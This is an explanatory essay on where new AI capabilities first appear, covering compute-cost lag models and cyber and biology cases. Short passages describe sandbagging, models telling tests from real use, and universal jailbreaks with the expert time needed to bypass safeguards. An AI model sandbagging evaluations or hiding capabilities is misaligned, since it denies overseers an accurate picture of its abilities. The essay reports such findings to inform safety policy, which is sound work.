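# Where new AI capabilities first appear, and when safeguards must be ready

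## What is being claimed, and in what terms?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can carry out many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming or answering scientific questions. Developers train them on very large collections of data, and ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When a stronger model comes out, researchers try to find out what it can do that earlier ones could not. Most new abilities are welcome, but a few would also help a criminal or a hostile state, for instance by finding security flaws in software or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Governments and companies therefore have to decide when safeguards must be ready, and much of the argument about timing depends on a claim about where dangerous abilities first appear.

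The claim usually combines three assertions: new and potentially dangerous capabilities appear first in the most advanced models, society is least prepared for them there, and precautions should therefore follow what happens in those models.

1. New capabilities appear first in frontier models, that is, in general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that any model has reached at that date.
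2. Society is least prepared for a capability at the moment when it appears there.
3. Developers and governments should time their safeguards by what happens at the frontier.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, although they look like two premises and a conclusion. Even if frontier models do come first, society may be worse prepared a year later, when the capability has spread from the one company that was monitoring its use to thousands of strangers. Everyone may also be unprepared for a capability that doesn't involve a frontier model. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions researchers who had a narrow drug-discovery system look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

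The claim about timing also needs a premise about lead time, which is the time from deciding to build a safeguard until it works at the scale needed. If a defence takes ten years to build and the capability spreads within one, a government that waits for a frontier model to show the capability starts nine years late, even if it was right about where to look. Conversely, the frontier may still be the best place to watch even if society is least prepared long after a capability first appears, because the earliest warning comes from there.

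### Models, training and access

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for an international summit in 2023, describes two stages in making a language model. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across millions or billions of documents, and its predictions improve as it learns from its mistakes. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on smaller, selected data to specialise it or steer its behaviour. The result is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Pre-training uses the vast majority of the computing power and gives the model most of its core capabilities.

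Running a finished model is far cheaper than making it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars and inferred that many more people can afford to misuse such a model than to build one.

Whether those people get the chance depends on access. With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests through a website or an API (an interface for other software). The developer can screen those requests and shut out customers who break the rules. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Strictly, "open-source" also covers the code and training data, according to the glossary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.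 The weights are what matter for misuse, and publishing them cannot be undone. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer that later discovers a flaw can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

"Frontier" is the hardest of these words to define. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. That definition makes it nearly a tautology that a general model with dangerous capabilities is a frontier model. The UK government's introduction to the 2023 summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), instead used a relative definition: general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition is much better suited to testing the claim, but it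 is still somewhat circular. If ability could be ranked on a single scale, the first model to reach a new level would be a frontier model by definition, and the claim would need no evidence.

The claim has content because AI models can't be ranked on a single scale of ability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture. A model that trails overall can therefore be strong in one skill. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that smaller open models with special training in persuasion could rival larger, more expensive ones.

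### Having a capability and being found to have it

A capability is a kind of problem that a model can solve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish it from performance, which a developer can measure directly, for example by the model's error in predicting text. Capabilities are harder to quantify, and testers have to infer them from trials.

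The usual way to measure a capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In most of its tests, the UK AI Security Institute gives a model ten attempts at each task and reports the average success rate. Its cybersecurity tasks range from novice level to work that normally requires more than ten years of human experience. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks; by the autumn of 2025 the best completed half. The date when models acquired this capability depends on the success rate required. Requiring only one success gives an early date, while models had still not reached nine successes in ten by the end of the series. Any statement that a capability "appeared" in a given month depends on such a threshold, even if it is unstated. The Institute also cautions that success on controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world, where cost,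 delay and difficult conditions are obstacles.

A good score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a bad score shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much effort, did not get the model to do them. Users of early language models found that asking for step-by-step reasoning considerably improved the same models' answers to mathematical problems. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work into steps. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved set-up reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the text budget that a plain one used. The Institute therefore warns that its figures may understate what models can do.

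More troublingly, a test might miss a capability because the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can do this when told to, but a search of more than 2,700 records of its past tests found no model reasoning openly about doing so unprompted. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

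Late discoveries also make it harder to date a capability's first appearance. If someone finds a new way of prompting a 2030 model in 2031 and it reveals a new ability, the ability dates from 2030, because the model already had it. But if the ability depends on a tool that nobody had built until 2031, it seems more natural to attribute it to the model and tool together and date it to 2031.

### Five dates in the life of a capability

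The table distinguishes the stages using an example in which the capability, events and months are all invented. In the example, a model can look at a photograph of the circuit board inside an electronic door lock and write a program that opens every lock of that make.

| Date | Invented month | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Present in a trained model | March 2030 | A company finishes training a closed model that could do this. Nobody has tried. |
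| Discovered by testing | June 2030 | A tester gives the model a photograph and some programming tools, and the program opens the lock. |
| Available to selected outsiders | September 2030 | The company lets lock manufacturers and a few security firms use the model. |
| Matched by an open-weight model | June 2031 | Another developer publishes the weights of a model that does it equally well, though only on a rack of expensive chips. |
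| Cheap to run on ordinary hardware | December 2032 | A smaller model does it on a laptop. |

Between March and September 2030 there is only internal use, meaning use by the developer before outsiders have access. For the first half of that period, even the developer does not know about the capability. The adaptation buffer starts in June 2030 at the latest. This is Helen Toner's term for the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available.

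The lag between closed and open-weight models depends on when one starts counting. It is fifteen months from the end of training and nine from the day an outsider could first use the capability. An outside observer will normally see only the shorter figure. The same ambiguity occurs in real cases. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher, which did better on a wide range of benchmarks, in December 2021. The announcements were nineteen months apart, but DeepMind's documentation, as Anderljung and colleagues read it, suggests that Gopher existed by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 announcement.

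The order in the table is not fixed either. A thief can copy the weights before the developer gives any outsider access. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Discovery may come last, if people learn what an open-weight model can do only after downloading it. The last two dates should be kept separate because a free download is of limited use to someone without the hardware to run the model. When Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023, frontier models could seldom run on consumer hardware.

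### Where the argument comes from

The argument took its present shape in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation*, by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. Anderljung and colleagues base it on three problems. Dangerous capabilities can arise without the developer predicting or noticing them, partly because nobody can test a general model on everything it might be asked to do. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent harm, since users keep finding ways round the restrictions. Models also proliferate through open release, imitation or theft. A developer may therefore release a dangerous model without knowing it, and criminals and hostile governments may have it before any regulator can react. Anderljung and colleagues propose oversight from development onwards. They also think it may be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous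 frontier capabilities until developers can show that safe deployment is feasible, just as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

Anderljung and colleagues list five cases as evidence of fast proliferation, with times ranging from "immediate" to about two years. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the cases measure different things. Gopher was a rival company's closed model. Alpaca was an attempt by Stanford researchers to imitate ChatGPT for under $600 by training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. The public did get the model in the other three cases: LLaMA itself, the face generator StyleGAN, and OpenFold, a reproduction of DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2. But StyleGAN and OpenFold are narrow systems, which the paper's own definition of the frontier excludes. Anderljung and colleagues concede that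 the examples are not necessarily typical. The examples do show that capabilities spread, but not how fast a dangerous one would spread.

In the same year, Pilz and colleagues made the plainest claim about first appearance, which is that dangerous capabilities first appear in models trained by whoever spends most on computing. They reason that such capabilities probably require high performance, which the biggest spenders reach first. They deduce this from a simplified model of costs and present it as likely. They also say that the success of society's defences depends on the time between the discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or careless people. This makes the length of that interval at least as important as when it starts.

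Governments adopted the vocabulary within months. On 1 and 2 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Later documents repeat its sentence "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". One reason the signatories gave for these risks was that the capabilities in question "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They included some narrow AI in the sentence about the frontier, and the UK hosts had admitted beforehand that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. The chair's statement from the UK government recorded that participants found potential leaps in capability particularly pressing, alongside misuse and loss of control.

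All this shows what governments agreed to worry about, but it is not evidence that they were right. The declaration also leaves out one third of the claim, because it does not compare society's readiness when a capability first appears with its readiness later. Participants did raise the later period at the summit's roundtables. According to the chairs' summaries, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), one group noted that a developer cannot withdraw an open model after release, and another that society may need more resilience for a world where the spread of capable AI is normal. Bengio and colleagues carried the Bletchley sentence forward into 2026, and they call the resulting difficulty for policymakers an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

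### Safeguards on the model and defences in the world

Whether action counts as early depends on the precaution being taken. The UK AI Security Institute applies the term "safeguards" only to technical measures AI companies use to prevent misuse of their models. A broader definition is better for discussing timing, because some of the slowest and most important precautions don't involve the model.

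*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to sort them by tracing harm along a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to further damage. Safeguards on the model act at the first two links by changing what models can do or who can have them. In the lock example, the company could train its model to refuse photographs of locks, restrict access to approved customers, and guard the weights against theft.

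Measures further down the chain take the capability and its spread as given, and Bernardi and colleagues call them adaptation. Some make the dangerous use harder or less attractive, as a credible prospect of prosecution does for burglars who use AI. Others stop the use from succeeding, as when the manufacturer redesigns the lock and replaces the vulnerable part in every door. Others limit the damage after a break-in, as insurance does. Software patches, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and vaccines are real-world defences of the same general kind. Bernardi and colleagues compare the division between earlier measures and adaptation to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

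The two groups fail in different ways. A company can quickly add a refusal to its own model, but determined people get past it. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's restrictions across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested by late 2025. The effort required did grow, however. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The problem is worse with an open-weight model, because users can easily remove the refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot repair the copies.

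Safeguards on the model also protect only against the models that have them. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to matter more as training costs fall and more developers appear, because some will release models without restrictions and some countries will let them. They conclude that society needs both kinds of measure. Seger and colleagues connect the two, saying that a model too risky to publish at first may become safe to publish once society is more resilient. In the lock example, the original company's refusals lose most of their value in June 2031, when anyone with the hardware can get an unrestricted copy of the capability. A redesigned lock still works after that date if the manufacturer has fitted it to the doors.

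## Why would new capabilities appear first in the most expensive models?

The main reason to expect new capabilities to appear first in the most expensive models is that better models generally take more computing power, or compute, to train. Pilz and colleagues deduced from a simplified cost model that the developers who spend the most reach new capabilities first. The same cost model also explains why others follow.

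### What happens when training gets cheaper

Training gets cheaper for two reasons. Hardware improves, and the number of calculations per dollar from machine learning chips doubled about every two years. Methods also improve, so the same result takes fewer calculations. The compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model to that accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

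An investment i buys a compute budget b = h(i), where h depends on current hardware. That compute yields performance p = a(b), where a depends on current methods. Performance is therefore a(h(i)), which rises over time for every i because hardware and methods both improve. Any given level of performance then costs less than before, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Any given investment also buys more performance, and this performance effect benefits the biggest spenders too.

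Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a second company with a moderate budget, and an individual, all with constant budgets. Capability X requires a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the big spender reaches X first, then the second company, then the individual. By then, the big spender has moved on to capabilities that the other two cannot afford. The order stays the same because all three receive the same efficiency improvements.

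Real developers differ from these three in several ways. The leaders have increased their budgets, with investment rising thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the biggest spenders. They also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in some detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes lengthen the lead, while open release and theft shorten it by letting people use a model without paying to train it.

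Pilz and colleagues also acknowledge that narrow models can be an exception. Training the protein-structure system AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The economic argument therefore applies to general-purpose models but much less to narrow ones.

### How long should a follower take?

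Adding numbers makes the model more useful, but this requires a measure called effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI (a research organisation that tracks trends in AI), defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods and data. If a developer adopts methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute triples even if it buys no more chips.

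Suppose that a capability needs effective compute E and that the leader reaches E today. A follower has 1/R of the leader's effective compute, so it has E/R. If this grows by a factor g every year, the follower has (E/R) × gᵗ after t years, which equals E when gᵗ = R. The lag is therefore

t = ln R / ln g

With R = 100, the follower arrives after 4.2 years if g is 3 and after 2.6 years if g is 6. The lag doesn't depend on E, so in this model easy and hard capabilities spread equally fast. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of R, a large advantage delays the follower surprisingly little. Raising R from 10 to 100 only doubles the lag.

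The same formula also gives the advantage, R, that would produce an observed lag. If a follower arrives four months after the leader, R is the cube root of g, which is 1.4 for g = 3 and 1.8 for g = 6. In either case, the leader would have less than twice the follower's effective compute.

That is hard to reconcile with what developers spend. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. For R = 10, the formula predicts a lag of 1.3 to 2.1 years. Yet *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheaper open-weight models often match expensive closed ones in less than a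 year.

Part of the explanation is that followers' budgets grow too. Bengio and colleagues estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. If a follower's training compute grows by a factor b each year, its effective compute grows by g × b, and the lag becomes ln R / ln(gb). With b = 5, effective compute grows 15-fold or 30-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious figure of about 10-fold, multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 from hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from methods, then rounding down.

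| Yearly growth of the follower's effective compute | Lag if R = 100 | Lag if R = 10 | R implied by a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (better methods only) | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 |
| 6 (better methods only) | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 |
| 10 (*From AGI to ASI*) | 2.0 years | 1.0 year | 2.2 |
| 15 (methods 3, training compute 5) | 1.7 years | 10 months | 2.5 |
| 30 (methods 6, training compute 5) | 1.4 years | 8 months | 3.1 |

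With growing budgets, a follower closes a tenfold gap in compute in eight to ten months. To catch up in four months, it would have to make up another factor of three or four by other means. Imitation could provide about that much. Epoch AI judges that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, though it calls the evidence patchy. It expects copying the leaders' ideas to help less, because ideas also travel from small developers to large ones, and a developer that copies an idea on the day of release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run.

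A short lag therefore suggests that followers are quickly increasing their spending as well as imitating the leaders. A lag that stays short for several years is even stronger evidence that their spending is growing. If the leader's training compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's did not grow, then at g = 3 the lag would lengthen by about a year and a half every year.

Two things complicate this inference. First, the length of the lag depends on whether it is counted from a model's release or from its first internal use. Six months of internal use before release would turn a four-month lag into a ten-month one, and the implied R, with better methods alone, would rise from 1.4–1.8 to 2.5–4.5. Second, a follower can distil only from a model that already exists and that it can query, so to the extent that short lags come from distillation, they indicate that another developer went first.

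### How fast do methods improve?

All these results depend on g, which nobody knows with much precision. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central estimate of 6 and a range from 1 to 50. If g were 1 and budgets stayed flat, the follower would never reach the capability. If g were 50, even a follower with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute would reach it in only 14 months.

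The range is wide because of how the calculation works. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a statistical model that puts every model's capability on a single scale. To estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta had trained four models of different sizes in the same way, so differences in capability should reflect compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, capability also rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what compute could explain. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

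The 0.168 is the weak point because it comes from only twelve models. Using the second LLaMA generation alone gives a 4-fold annual saving, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold one. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range from 3 to 40.

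Older estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. It also cites a 3.2-fold annual fall in the price of running open-weight models of fixed ability, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's review found error bars running from 1.1 to 300. It gives a rough guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

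The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at followers. For each score on an index of benchmarks, it tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach that score. This fell 16-fold a year by one averaging method and about 60-fold by another. Commenters on the full post objected that the results for individual scores varied absurdly, from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. The author accepted that the exact numbers were unreliable and gave an overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

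The lag formula should use the rate among followers. At 16-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute reaches the leader's current level in ten months, even on a flat budget. At 60-fold, it takes seven months. These rates already include the benefits of distillation and of knowing that something is possible, so adding imitation separately would count it twice.

The formula also assumes that new methods help everyone equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested whether gains depend on the size of the training run and found the effect negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this. In its experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the design behind today's language models beat an older one by a factor of 6.3 in small training runs and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. If this is right, frontier developers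 would gain far more than small ones from the same discovery, and followers would fall further behind even if they matched every increase in the leader's budget. The evidence is inconclusive because the experiments used small models and the estimate for frontier models extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the pattern may also exist because developers were building large models and so found methods that suit them.

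Small developers have nonetheless made large gains. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest model that could reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the compute required fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with minor ones included. Better training data, some of it written by stronger models, would help explain why the smallest models improved so much.

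### Does the largest training run make the best model?

Mertens and colleagues also provide the best statistical support for the economic argument. In their data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, training compute accounted for 77% of the best early model's performance and 88% of the best late model's. The top model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in methods shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

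The link is much looser for individual models. Even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for the developer and the release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. A tenfold difference in compute is well within that spread. A follower with an unusually efficient model could therefore sometimes beat a leader with an inefficient one, which can't happen in the model of Pilz and colleagues.

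The best late model in these data was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but the company's next flagship, GPT-5, broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks. Had the earlier trend continued, training GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ calculations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

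The explanation is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training, rather than $200 million, to reach the same performance. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed.

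Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon cost as much as pre-training. After that, further progress would again require larger training runs.

GPT-5 shows that the largest training run doesn't always produce the most capable model, but it is consistent with the claim that the biggest spenders come first. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run shrank. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Developers find methods such as reasoning training through those experiments. Total spending on research is therefore a better guide to where new capabilities will appear than the size of any one model's training run,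 though it is harder for outsiders to observe.

Compute used to answer a question further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because reasoning models usually do better when they can work on a problem for longer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that this compute can directly replace training compute, so that halving one and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. If so, someone whose model had a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader today by using ten times as much compute on each answer. That would be ruinously expensive for a company with millions of customers, but someone with a single important target might be able to afford it. This substitution can't continue indefinitely, since Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing returns from longer reasoning on long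 tasks.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many more companies may produce frontier models if larger pre-training runs stop being the main source of progress. Laws that identify frontier models by training compute may then miss some important ones.

### Do small budgets catch up in the end?

A different objection accepts that the leaders have more compute but denies that it will help them for long. Gundlach and colleagues start from a well-established regularity about loss, the error that a model makes in predicting text. If a developer uses a training budget of C calculations efficiently, the loss is about

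L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, and lowering the loss takes steadily more compute as it nears that floor. Halving the remaining distance takes nearly 90 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader with a developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. If they start level, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years, peaks at about 0.20 and then shrinks. After ten years the leader has more than 300,000 times as much effective compute, but the gap is only about 0.09. With an older estimate of the exponent relating loss to compute, the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three.

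Under the lag formula, the small developer needs until year 19 to reach the loss that the leader reaches in year 10, and this lag grows every year. The small developer's loss is still close to the leader's, so the importance of the lag depends on whether any important capability requires the last small reductions in loss.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most new capabilities won't appear first in the most expensive models, because benchmark scores level off. Their evidence is mixed. The gap on MMLU-Pro between the best models and those that are cheap to run narrowed, but when they compared models by size, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on data written by other models. A model that learns by trial and error might keep acquiring new skills after one that imitates human text has run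 out of things to learn.

Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom wrote the earlier paper, reply that the answer depends on what one measures. They prove that the gap always closes eventually if the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap generally persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute.

The two kinds of measure can describe the same skill. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a task and another in 0.5%. Their scores on single steps are almost equal, at 99% and 99.5%. But if one mistake ruins the whole task, the first model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps and the second about 138. Each further halving of the error rate would again double the length of task a model could complete half the time, even after the scores on single steps had become indistinguishable.

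Even where developers with small budgets catch up, the leader gets there first, and the gap widens before it narrows. The argument from diminishing returns is therefore mostly about how long a lead matters, which differs between dangerous capabilities. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon may be similar, because once a model can do it reliably, most of the potential harm is already possible, and developers with small budgets will eventually reach the same point. An attack on a network whose defenders are adapting is more like a match between two chess programs, where even a small advantage can keep deciding the result.

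## Have new capabilities in fact appeared there first?

If the economic argument is right, new general abilities should appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, while narrow scientific abilities could appear almost anywhere. Events since 2020 broadly fit this prediction. The table lists ten first appearances, each of an ability at a particular standard of performance.

| Capability | Date | First system known to have it | Frontier general-purpose model? | How people established it |
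|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting many protein structures almost as accurately as laboratories measure them | November 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | No, specialised | Blind contest |
| Multi-step reasoning on word problems | January 2022 | Very large language models, prompted to write out their steps | Yes | Researchers tried a new prompt on existing models |
| Proposing toxic molecules in large numbers | 2022 | A drug-design model | No, specialised | Computer predictions only |
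| New result on an open mathematical problem, using a language model | December 2023 | DeepMind's FunSearch | Partly | Others can check the result |
| Beating biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions | Early 2024 | A leading language model | Yes | UK AI Security Institute tests |
| Writing workable laboratory instructions | Late 2024 | A leading language model | Yes | UK AI Security Institute tests, some confirmed in a laboratory |
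| Completing an expert-level cybersecurity task | 2025 | A leading language model | Yes | UK AI Security Institute tests |
| Designing a complete, working virus genome | 2025 | Evo 1 and Evo 2 | No, specialised | Laboratory growth of the viruses |
| Reliably building software exploits from start to finish | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Developer's tests and outside benchmarks |
| Completing two long simulated attacks on computer networks | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | UK AI Security Institute tests |

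Frontier general-purpose models came first in six of the ten cases. The cases are prominent ones, not a random sample, so the count doesn't estimate how often such models come first. Four of the six also depend on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which mainly tests frontier models.

The evidence behind the rows varies widely. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so it could not have learned the answers in advance. The biology result comes from a private set of more than 280 questions, on which people with doctorates scored 38%. The UK AI Security Institute rated the feasibility of models' laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, then tried some of them in a laboratory.

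An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw in software. Most of the evidence that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to build exploits reliably comes from Anthropic itself. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model built 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, built two in several hundred attempts. If one success were enough to count, the capability would have first appeared in Opus 4.6 or an older model. Opus 4.6 was also a frontier model, so the answer in the fourth column would stay the same. Outsiders who used Mythos Preview broadly agree with Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare described it as more than a refinement of earlier frontier models, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026)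 puts it about seven months ahead of the trend on an index made mostly of exploit-building benchmarks, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

In the simulated attacks, the model has to find and carry out a chain of steps by itself on a network of several machines. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's networks. On one network it succeeded in three of ten attempts, and Epoch AI notes that every other model had failed all ten. The networks had no active defenders, so the row shows only that the model can attack an undefended network.

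Mathematics is harder to classify. FunSearch combined a language model that wrote short programs with an evaluator that scored them and fed the best ones back to the model. It improved on the best known solution to one version of a problem about sets of points with no three in a line. Neither the language model nor the evaluator could have done this alone. If the capability were defined without the words "using a language model", its first appearance would be much earlier, since an automated theorem prover settled an open question in algebra in 1996.

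### Specialised models in biology and chemistry

All three clear exceptions are in biology and chemistry. Fabio Urbina and colleagues found the toxic molecules by redirecting the drug-discovery model that Anderljung and colleagues mention. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, adds that the search took under six hours and that some of the new structures were predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Nobody made the molecules, so, as the review points out, the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but the toxicity of the new structures is still a prediction.

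The genome result is stronger because it produced working viruses. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Using the well-studied phage ΦX174 as a template, they obtained 16 viable phages. One used an evolutionarily distant DNA-packaging protein, so the designs were more than light edits of the template. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* explains that the two Evo models learned from genetic sequences much as ChatGPT learned from novels and internet posts, and that bacteriophages do not infect people.

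The 2025 preprint of the same work, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, uses the phrase "frontier genome language models". But calling Evo a frontier model would rescue the general claim only by making it circular again, since the best system in any field is at the frontier of that field. The claim would also not help governments decide which developers to watch.

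The fine-tuned models from the phage work were free to download when the researchers announced their result, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*, so there was no period in which one company could control access while others prepared. Using the capability still required laboratory skill, and the models designed viruses that are harmless to humans. But *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 article on reviewing such models before people build them, reports concern that similar methods might extend to small viruses with pandemic potential.

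AlphaFold's small training budget suggests that spending is a poor guide to where abilities of this kind will appear. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that a government that looks only at training compute might not act until the risk is already apparent. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats compute as a strong predictor of what chatbots can do, but calls it an open question how well compute predicts what biological tools can do.

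People also mean two different things by a dangerous biological capability. In a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts thought that general-purpose models mainly help more people do what specialists already can, whereas specialised tools may extend what specialists can do. New kinds of design may therefore appear first in small scientific models, while help for novices may appear first in frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute has evidence that frontier models help novices. When it asked people without the relevant expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus, those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet.

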